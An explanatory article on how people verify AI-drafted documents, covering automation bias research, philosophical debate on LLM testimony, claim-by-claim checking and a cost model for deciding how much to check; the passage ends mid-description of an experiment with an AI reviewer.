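# Checking AI-generated text: how people verify it and how automation bias weakens the check

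## What it means to check AI-generated text

Checking AI-generated text means finding out whether an AI-drafted document is right before a person approves, signs or sends it. Most of the systems that draft these documents are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and write by producing likely continuations. In many offices, people who used to write letters or summaries themselves now receive finished drafts and are responsible for them.

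Suppose a drainage officer at a town council is asked to approve a three-page briefing on flood repairs within two hours. An LLM wrote it from an eighty-page report by consulting engineers, and it reads well. The briefing lists the cost of the repairs as £2.4 million instead of the £4.2 million in the engineers' report. It also omits the engineers' warning, on page 61, that one embankment may not hold through another winter. Its statement that the council owns the culvert under the station road surprises her but is correct.

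The council needs the officer to verify the text, which means comparing its claims with evidence outside it. In her case, that means opening the engineers' report. People also use the word "checking" for activities that would not help her. A proofreader looks at wording, and the wording of "£2.4 million" is fine. Detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. That matters to a teacher marking essays, but the officer already knows the answer, and it doesn't help her check the claims about the embankment.

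### Why fluent text can still be wrong

An LLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of existing writing, and afterwards they usually tune it further so that people find its answers helpful. Those numbers come to hold a lot of true information, because information such as the location of Paris helps the model predict sentences about Paris. But no step in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the world. An invented court case with plausible parties and a plausible year has the same form as a real one. Researchers use "fabrication" or "hallucination" to mean content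 that an AI system presents as fact but that has no basis in the world or in its source.

With human authors, polish is at least a weak clue to accuracy, since someone who has not understood an engineering report will usually write a muddled summary of it. Readers can't use this clue with LLM prose, which is about equally smooth whether the content is right or wrong. Developers have made these systems much more accurate, partly by letting them search for and read documents, but the remaining errors read just like the correct text. A pleasant tone may even go with more errors. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored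 about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

### How a check goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The officer shows it if she remembers a figure above £4 million from a site meeting, sees £2.4 million in the briefing, and decides that she must have misremembered. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. She shows this if she stops opening the engineers' reports after thirty accurate briefings. She may then never notice a conflict between a briefing and a report.

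The resulting mistakes are called errors of commission and errors of omission. In the first, a person accepts something wrong in the system's output, as when the officer approves the £2.4 million. In the second, a person misses something because the output left it out, as with the embankment. Omissions are especially hard to catch in text because the reader has no sentence to doubt. To find one, the officer would have to read the source while asking herself what the briefing should include.

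Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Accepting the wrong cost is over-reliance, so the term overlaps heavily with commission, but it is useful because it is paired with under-reliance. If the officer strikes out the correct line about the culvert because she does not trust a machine on property matters, she has under-relied, and her check has made the briefing worse. A reviewer who rejected every statement would make no errors of commission, so a low count of accepted errors is not enough to show that someone checks well.

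### Bainbridge and the leftover job

The problem is older than AI-written text, and its classic statement is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators must then watch that the automatic system works properly and take over, or call someone who can, when it does not. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at the watching and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

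Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. People also learn how a plant behaves only by operating it and getting feedback, so someone who has merely watched for years may be an inexperienced operator again. Yet something has usually gone wrong when they step in, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but someone who has to intervene suddenly hasn't had that chance.

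Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Even for an attentive operator, it is unclear on what grounds to overrule the computer, since the company installed it because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

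Decades later, Barry Strauch returned to the paper in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* and restated part of its argument more generally: people remain part of any such system, so removing them from its operation does not remove the potential for human error.

The half-hour limit probably does not apply directly to the drainage officer, since it concerns continuous watching and she can reread a briefing. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The point about working knowledge seems to apply much better. If the officer had written the briefing herself, she would have read the eighty pages and would probably know about the embankment. As the approver, she knows only what is in the draft, unless she does the reading that the draft was supposed to spare her. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which this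 kind of duplication made performance worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### The cockpit experiments

Bainbridge's paper made an argument using evidence from other fields. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues at NASA began to measure the effect directly. In *Automation Bias*, they defined the bias as the errors of omission and commission that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for information.

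Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, has the cleanest comparison of people working with and without a computer aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

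| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for students who had only their instruments, and they followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid prevented many ordinary lapses and introduced fewer new ones, mostly where the aid was wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the new errors are, which a total score does not measure.

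The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81% on average. They relied on the aid even though they underrated it, so excessive trust does not seem to explain the result, at least not in any simple way. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

These were students on an unfamiliar task, but professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message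 alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Skitka also tested some remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which allowed them to verify the aid's directives. Others were told they must verify them, and a third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Neither the second person nor the on-screen prompt measurably changed either kind of error. Teaching students about the errors helped somewhat with commission, as those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 under the usual instructions, but it did not reduce omissions. The result for pairs needs some caution because the co-pilots had multiplication problems to work through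 while they monitored, though a second reader in an office usually has other work too.

Bad advice was easier to catch in the simulator in one way, because the contradicting evidence was infallible and appeared on the same screen, whereas the officer's is on page 61 of another document. But the simulator allowed less time. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, while the officer has two hours.

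### Attention as the common cause

People might follow advice that their instruments contradict because they don't look at the instruments, or because they look but give the advice more weight. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention plays a central role. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same processes, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and it is easy to neglect a task that a machine already handles. The neglect usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right, so experience tends to reinforce it.

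They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "stop entirely", since the trained students still followed more than two of six wrong directives.

People can also be inattentive while they check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three routes to an error of commission. A person may skip the check, may look at the contradicting information without taking it in, or may take it in and discount it. The second route matters to anyone who manages reviewers, because a record of opened files would not reveal it. The officer could open the engineers' report at the right page, glance at £4.2 million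 and still approve £2.4 million.

### From cockpits to drafts

Commentators have since applied Bainbridge's argument to office work. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation*, for example, considers AI agents that do white-collar jobs while a human monitors them. Bengio and colleagues provide the broadest recent summary of the evidence in a survey of AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They treat both kinds of error as documented for older, non-AI automation, and report evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that evidence from tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since their previous edition in January 2025. In one study of people writing with a chatbot, the model's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions. A reviewer's judgement, which is supposed to catch errors,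 may therefore move towards the draft, a complication that did not arise in the cockpit.

They are more guarded about the size of the effect, saying that its strength and persistence "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability." They also call the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, citing a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding about effort is discouraging for verification, because nearly all the work of verifying is going to the source. Skitka's "Verify" prompt shows that a change to the interface can easily have no effect. The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots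 accountable, though other researchers have reported less bias when people had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study relevant to Bainbridge's worry about fading skill. After several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without the AI was about 6% lower. This is only one study, and they call for more work on whether such changes last. They list several possible remedies, including giving people accurate expectations of a system early on, making them think slowly before they accept its output, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff over-rely on AI. They expect the effectiveness of any remedy to depend heavily on the setting. People often hand work to AI systems because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do the work themselves removes some of the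 benefit they wanted from the system.

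## Working out what the text claims before judging it

The interpretive step is settling what a text asserts, implies and leaves out before judging whether it is right. The drainage officer has to do this before she can compare a sentence in her briefing with the engineers' report. Suppose the sentence is "The repairs should protect the station road." That might mean that the road will stay dry in an ordinary winter, or that it will survive a once-in-a-century flood. "Should" might express a forecast, or only the purpose of the work. The engineers' report could support one of these readings and contradict another.

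Readers mostly work out what a text claims without noticing that they are doing it. Videla (2023), in *Echoes of Intelligence*, draws on the semiotician Umberto Eco to describe how much readers add to a text. One example is a sign in the London Underground: "Dogs must be carried on the escalator." Passengers understand that the rule applies only if they have a dog and that it refers to this escalator today, and they assume that someone with authority put the sign up. Human authors count on readers to fill such gaps, and readers in turn picture an author with certain knowledge and intentions. Videla argues that "LLMs demand interpretation" because readers fill the gaps in LLM text in the same way, even though it has no authorial intention behind it.

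If one of the engineers had written the sentence about the station road, the officer could work out fairly safely what size of flood it meant. She knows what size the firm usually designs for, and she could phone to ask. But she can't tell from the wording whether the LLM's sentence summarizes a calculation on page 40 or is just a likely way to end a paragraph about repairs.

### The argument that LLM text is not testimony

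TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, turned this difference into an argument with four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, LLM text does not have that thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot play the part in communication that human text plays.
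4. People should therefore not share LLM text as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it as if someone had.

TsviBT argues that the right reaction to a text depends on where it came from. This is a reply to an objection to the first step, that readers only meet the text, so two identical texts should have the same effect whatever produced them. TsviBT lists what a speaker takes on by asserting something. The speaker uses words in roughly the shared sense and can clarify them, believes the claim for good reasons, thinks it relevant to the listener, and will go on thinking about it if someone finds a problem. The speaker also stakes some reputation on the claim, which lets other people keep track of who is reliable on which subjects.

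People who can question a speaker can also trace a claim to its origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has only one witness, though he thought he had two. LLM text hides such chains because it tends to repeat a rough consensus without sources. TsviBT adds that people with no reason to show off will usually admit ignorance of a mildly specialised topic, and that LLMs admit it much less often.

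An engineer who knew about the weak embankment would have mentioned it in a summary, so the lack of a warning in an engineer's summary is some evidence that the embankments are sound. The lack of a warning in the LLM's briefing is much weaker evidence. The officer would therefore be wrong to read both documents the same way, even if every sentence in both were true.

### Claims that need no author, and claims that do

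One commenter on the essay compared two imaginary posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The second contains Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If an LLM produced both posts, the commenter argued, the number still disproves the conjecture, which anyone can check, but the accounts are worthless. The commenter added that this is true whether or not readers can tell that an LLM was involved.

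This seems right, and it limits the argument considerably. For proofs, code and facts that someone can look up, being correct matters more than what the author was thinking. But a reader still has to interpret them. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, but someone must still make sure that it proves the theorem people wanted. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building software, takes a similar position on code. Its proposed *LLVM AI tool policy* would let contributors use AI but require them to understand the result and answer reviewers' questions about it themselves.

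The officer's briefing contains both sorts of claim. The cost of the repairs is like the number, since checking the engineers' report settles it. "Officers consider the remaining risk acceptable" is more like the veterans' accounts. No document can make it true if no officer has actually considered the risk. In that case, the sentence has to be removed or an officer has to consider the risk.

### Whether there is a mind behind the text

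Other commenters rejected the second step. One thought that anyone who interacts with LLMs can see thought processes at work. This commenter expected to end up answering TsviBT with "planes do fly", meaning that a machine can do something without doing it the way an animal does. Another disputed the essay's description of LLM text as having no mind behind it that investigates, and pointed to a model that had written code and corrected itself during a scientific task. TsviBT answered that LLMs may well have the mental states needed for grammar or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper ones that generate new concepts. Systems that search, run code and revise their own answers are now common, so the claim about investigation looks weak unless "investigate" has a narrow meaning.

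Philosophers also disagree about whether an LLM can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects the arguments. Those in favour are that chatbots are useful because they are informative, that they seem to switch between stating, asking and pretending, and that they often defend or retract a statement when challenged. Those against are that chatbots may not understand their output, may have no beliefs or intentions, and may be unable to keep track of what a listener thinks. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops in people.

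In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion: a speaker's output must have the function of describing the world, and other people must be able to sanction the speaker. They think that models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second, since a chatbot has no interests that a loss of credibility would harm. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaints button. The complaints change the thermometer, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it.

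*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of cooperation. Cooperative speakers consider the listener's aims and care about getting things right for them. People normally pass on knowledge in this way, and Almotahari argues that present LLMs can't. One objection is that passengers learn just as much from a computer's airport announcement as from an employee's. Almotahari can accept that they learn something, because people also learn the time from a reliable clock, even though the clock is an indicator and not an informant like a person who tells them the time.

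The clock is a helpful comparison for someone checking a draft. People trust a clock because of its record and because they know how it goes wrong, and they don't excuse a wrong time by assuming the clock meant well. The comparison doesn't extend to meaning, because the sentence about the station road can be read in several ways, whereas a clock face has one standard reading.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and defends the claim in its title, though it also allows that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. *Is AI Writing Still Nonsense?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that meaning always arises in the reader, whoever or whatever produced the text. It compares a text to a recipe, which contains no food until somebody cooks. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), disputes over what LLMs can do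 stem from deep disagreements about language and cognition, so they probably won't end soon. The officer doesn't need to settle the question, because the LLM won't be at the council meeting to explain what "should" meant, even if it has a mind.

### The person who sends the text

Somebody has to answer for the briefing, and one philosophical proposal is that the LLM speaks as a proxy for someone else. Williams and Bayne discuss an example in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. Although she says the words, the request is his. They doubt that the proposal fits ordinary chatbot conversations, where it is often unclear whose proxy the chatbot would be. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy view, because it leaves nobody properly responsible for what the chatbot produces.

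An approved document seems an easier case, because the person who signs it plainly adopts it. Butlin and Viebahn accept that AI systems can generate proxy assertions for people. But while a father who sends his daughter to say something already knows what it is, an officer who signs an AI-generated draft knows what she is asserting only if she has worked it out from the draft.

TsviBT makes the same point without relying on the second step, arguing that even if LLMs turn out to be minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. LessWrong's moderators adopted this version when they rewrote their rules in 2026, explaining in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that it is enough that someone else produced the text. Otherwise, a reader who asks an author "Why are you so confident of this?" may learn that the author didn't write that sentence and isn't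 confident of it.

Under the new rules, authors must put "LLM output" in labelled blocks. The term covers text an LLM wrote and a person edited, as well as a person's text an LLM substantially revised. It excludes light editing, code, and a person's own prose about facts an LLM helped to find. The moderators warn that LLM editing often changes a text's meaning by rephrasing, swapping words or adding qualifiers, and that authors easily miss these changes.

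Most documents mix human and LLM writing, and the rules fit them awkwardly. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes the LLM's text. One commenter, who dictates drafts and has an LLM tidy them before a final edit, suggested that authors might instead declare that they stand behind a piece as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people, including some of the forum's most respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. This is the moderator's impression, which nobody seems to have measured, but it should worry anyone who approves drafts after a quick edit.

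Another moderator cared less about false first-person statements than about whether each sentence is worth reading, which authors vouch for by posting at all. People who approve a briefing also vouch for the choice of what to include, because the council will assume that the three pages contain what it most needs to know.

### What statement-by-statement checking finds

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a kind of writing more consistently than a claim's speaker, source, exact wording and "defeaters", the facts that would undermine the claim. If so, an LLM's summary of an engineering report will reliably sound like engineering, and its errors will mostly be in names, sources, quotations and exceptions.

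Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity...*, compared consent-form texts drafted by an LLM with ones written by physicians. Physicians at a Beijing hospital had written the texts for 70 patients about to receive targeted drugs for rheumatic disease. The researchers gave an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-pro, information from the same patients' records and had it write its own versions. Two physicians checked every clinical statement in the 140 texts against the records, and a third settled their disagreements. Besides fabrications, they counted inaccuracies, which misstate something in the record, and omissions of something the form should contain.

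| Texts containing this type of error | LLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Fabrication | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |

Only the difference in fabrications was statistically significant. The LLM may omit less, but with 70 pairs of texts the difference in omissions could be due to chance. The LLM's prompt also listed the required content. The physicians' template had the same headings, but an LLM may follow such a list more consistently than a busy doctor. It might therefore omit more in a task like the officer's, where nobody has written down what the summary must contain.

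The fabrications were mostly medically plausible inferences that the LLM had presented as facts about the patient. A doctor who checks only whether such a text makes sense has little reason to question them. Three rheumatologists, who didn't know which texts came from the LLM, also scored all 140 for quality. They gave the LLM's texts a median of 60 points and the physicians' texts 50. They also had the patients' records in front of them and scored each text's fidelity to the record. The median fidelity score was 4 for both groups, and the small difference in the physicians' favour was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

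A check of each statement found a problem in more than a quarter of the LLM's texts, but the overall ratings from specialists with the evidence at hand barely reflected it. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since a text with one invented detail might still deserve a 4. Even so, the difference is a good reason to check a draft claim by claim.

### Splitting a text into claims

The check can proceed in four steps:

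1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. "The £4.2 million repairs, due to finish in March, will protect the station road" contains a cost, a date and a prediction.
2. Mark the scope of each claim (which places, people and period it covers), its hedges, such as "may" and "should", and anything it implies. "Complaints fell after the repairs" implies that the repairs were the reason.
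3. Name the evidence that would settle each claim, before looking for any.
4. Ask what a complete text would have included. It is best to write this list before reading the draft, starting from what its readers have to decide.

Some AI tools now do the splitting automatically, but people can also do it by hand. The third step guards against accepting whatever evidence is most convenient, especially the draft's own citations. A citation only tells the reader where to look. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper about a digital assistant for civil rights archives, reports earlier work that found citations significantly increased people's trust in a chatbot's output, even when the citations were random. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that an LLM made up.

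Sometimes a reader can't name any evidence because the claim has no clear meaning. *Is AI Writing Still Nonsense?* describes an LLM-generated paper that got several positive reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, before it was rejected. The paper had plain language, italicised key terms and a paragraph labelled "Key idea", yet the essayist could not work out what problem it was meant to solve. One reviewer also found it opaque throughout, and wondered whether it was too specialised or merely looked sophisticated. Readers who can't understand a sentence may assume the fault is theirs and keep quiet. It is safer to mark the sentence as unclear and treat that as a fault in the draft.

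For the fourth step, the officer might write that councillors need to know the cost, the timetable, who pays, and what could still go wrong after the repairs. For the last item, she would look for remaining risks in the engineers' report, which would lead her to page 61. The physicians who reviewed the consent forms could count omissions only because they too had a list of required content.

### A worked example

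Suppose a hospital manager asks an LLM whether the hospital should adopt AI-written consent forms. The following answer is invented for this example, and it contains deliberate errors:

> Hospitals can now let AI write their consent forms. Xie and colleagues compared 70 AI-written texts with 70 by physicians, and blinded specialists rated the AI texts higher. The same study showed that patients understand the AI texts better. Marlowe and Quist (2025) found that complaints fell by 38% after twelve hospitals adopted them. AI texts also omitted required information less often, in 8.6% of cases against 20.0%. The evidence therefore supports their use across medicine.

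| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists rated the AI texts higher | The scores in the consent-form study | Correct |
| Patients understand the AI texts better | A test of patients' understanding | The source is real but does not support the claim. No patients evaluated the texts, and the AI texts needed a higher reading level |
| Complaints fell by 38% in twelve hospitals | The paper by Marlowe and Quist | Fabricated. There is no such paper |
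| AI texts omitted information less often | The error counts in the study | The figures are correct, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| The evidence supports use across medicine | Studies in many specialties and hospitals | Overstated scope. The study covered one type of treatment in one department of one hospital |
| Hospitals can let AI write the forms | Trials of AI-written forms in use | Unsupported. The study advises against using them without a physician's review |

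The false claim about patients would be harder to catch than the invented paper. A quick search for Marlowe and Quist finds nothing, but the consent-form study is a real article on the right subject, so the manager has to open it and see whether it tested patients' understanding. The claim about omissions takes even more care to check, because both percentages are correct but imply something false.

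None of these rows reveals the paragraph's worst fault, which is that it doesn't mention fabrications. The reviewers found them in 19 of the AI texts and none of the physicians'. The manager might happen to notice this figure, because the article gives it beside the omission rates. She would know to look for it if she had written down in advance that the answer should cover the errors AI forms contain.

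If she never does, and just strikes out whatever fails the check, she is left with two accurate statements, that specialists rated the AI texts higher and that 8.6% of the AI texts had omissions, compared with 20.0% of the physicians' texts. A colleague who read only those statements would get a worse picture of the evidence than the study gives.

### When every sentence is accurate

A summary can also mislead through its tone or emphasis. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. The researchers had LLMs summarise news interviews and Amazon product reviews. Another model then labelled each source and summary as positive,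 negative or neutral, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed.

The published version reports that sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives the figure as 26.5% of reviews. The corresponding figure in the earlier version was an average over reviews and interviews together, so the published one probably covers both too, not only reviews as the university's wording suggests. Most of the models were small or old, and newer ones may do better.

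The researchers also asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. The paper and the university both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

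The experiment shows that a changed tone can greatly affect decisions, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary summary affects them, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version, such reversals made up only about 1% to 2% of the review summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. Another limitation is that the participants spent no money.

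The researchers also found that, in 10.12% of cases, the summaries gave more emphasis to the earlier parts of the source. The sources in the earlier version were fairly short, so the result can't be applied directly to an eighty-page report, but a summary with the same imbalance could underplay a warning on page 61.

Checking claims one at a time would miss much of this. If a review contains four complaints and one compliment, every sentence of a summary with one of each can be accurate. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe a similar fault in Amazon's AI summaries. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do, so fake reviews have too much influence on the summaries. A shopper could still find a review to support each sentence.

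To catch faults like these, the reader has to treat the overall impression as one more claim to check. The officer could write down in a sentence what a councillor would conclude from the briefing, for instance that the repairs will deal with the flooding, and then ask whether the engineers would agree. A shopper could compare the impression given by Amazon's summary with a sample of the reviews, but this helps only if the shopper can tell which reviews are fake.

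## Deciding how much to check and measuring whether it works

The officer has two hours, and tracing every claim in her briefing to the engineers' report could easily take longer. To decide how much checking is enough, she can use a simple cost model with four quantities:

- p is the probability that the draft contains an error that matters.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong items that a reviewer identifies as wrong.
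- t is the time the check takes, in minutes.
- L is the loss from an escaped error (one still in the text after review), also in minutes. If people will spend ten hours sorting out the consequences of a wrong figure, L is 600.

The expected cost of using a checked draft is then:

t + p(1 − c)L

The reader spends t minutes whether or not the text contains an error. The text contains an error with probability p, the reader misses it with probability 1 − c, and a missed error causes a loss of L. The formula leaves out the time spent prompting the AI and fixing any errors the reader finds.

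Suppose that one draft in ten contains a serious error, that an escaped error costs 600 minutes, and that a check takes 10.

| Way of working | Calculation | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Send the draft unchecked | 0.10 × 600 | 60 |
| Check it with a 30% catch rate | 10 + 0.10 × 0.70 × 600 | 52 |
| Check it with a 60% catch rate | 10 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 600 | 34 |
| Write the document oneself in 40 minutes, with a 2% error rate | 40 + 0.02 × 600 | 52 |

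At a 30% catch rate, using the AI draft is no better than writing the document oneself, and below 30% it is worse. A timesheet wouldn't show this, because a good check and a bad one both take 10 minutes. Below a catch rate of about 17%, the check isn't worth the 10 minutes, and sending the draft unread would be better than checking it.

L is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) suggests calculating the value of L at which the decision changes. With a 60% catch rate, using the AI draft in the example takes 30 minutes less than writing without AI, but 4% of the documents go out with an error instead of 2%. The draft is therefore worth using if the loss from an escaped error is less than 30 ÷ 0.02 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. A wrong date in a newsletter causes a much smaller loss than that, but a missing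 warning about an embankment could cause a far larger one. If the embankment failed, the average time saved over many documents would do little to make up for it.

Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

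The model also works for single claims, which is useful when time is short. If there is a 2% chance that the repair cost is wrong, and a wrong figure would waste 600 minutes, then a lookup that is sure to expose the error is worth up to 12 minutes of the officer's time, and it will take her perhaps two. If the date of a site visit also has a 2% chance of being wrong, but a wrong date would waste only ten minutes of someone's time, the same kind of lookup is worth up to 12 seconds.

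### When to stop

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association, that checking has no obvious stopping point. Writers generally know when a text is finished, or at least good enough, but checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find one, they have to correct it and check again, and if they find nothing, they have little to show for their time. Feigh calls the time and mental energy this takes the "verification burden".

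Under the cost model, checking should in principle stop when another minute would reduce the expected loss by less than a minute. Applying this rule requires knowing how the catch rate grows with time. Lijo assumes that as long as an error remains unfound, each further minute has the same chance of finding it. This assumption comes from search theory, which goes back to work for the US Navy in the 1940s. The catch rate after t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/k), where k is the average number of minutes needed to find an error. A 60% catch rate in 10 minutes implies that k is about 11 minutes.

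The expected total time becomes t + pL·e^(−t/k), which is lowest when t = k·ln(pL/k). In the example, the best t is about 19 minutes, which would catch 82% of errors and reduce the expected total time from 34 minutes to about 30.

At the best stopping point, the share of documents that go out with an error is p·e^(−t/k) = k/L, which does not depend on p. The share is about 1.8% whether 10% or 5% of the drafts contain errors. A reader with the better drafts should check for 11 minutes instead of 19 and will let through just as many errors. In Lijo's words, a better model "makes the work faster, not cleaner." The finished documents improve only once fewer than 1.8% of drafts contain errors, and at that point checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each figure to its page in the source, does reduce the number of errors that readers miss.

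Lijo presents this as a prediction, and nobody has tested it on people. The exact result depends on the assumption about searching, which can't be quite right for a short document because a reader can eventually check every claim in it. A weaker conclusion holds regardless of how the catch rate grows with time. Someone who underestimates the error rate will check for no longer than they should, and usually for less time, and will tend to let more errors through.

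Underestimating the share of drafts that are wrong also wastes more time than overestimating it. In the example, a reader who thinks 1% of drafts are wrong, when 10% are, will skip the check and lose an expected 60 minutes instead of 30. A reader who thinks every draft is wrong will check for 44 minutes and lose an expected 45 in total.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong estimate. The reviewer was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs, drafted by another AI model, that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number with two digits swapped or a figure from an earlier period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Its instructions were to count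 each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked about as much as this arithmetic implies it should. It nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it looked nothing up in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked every line.

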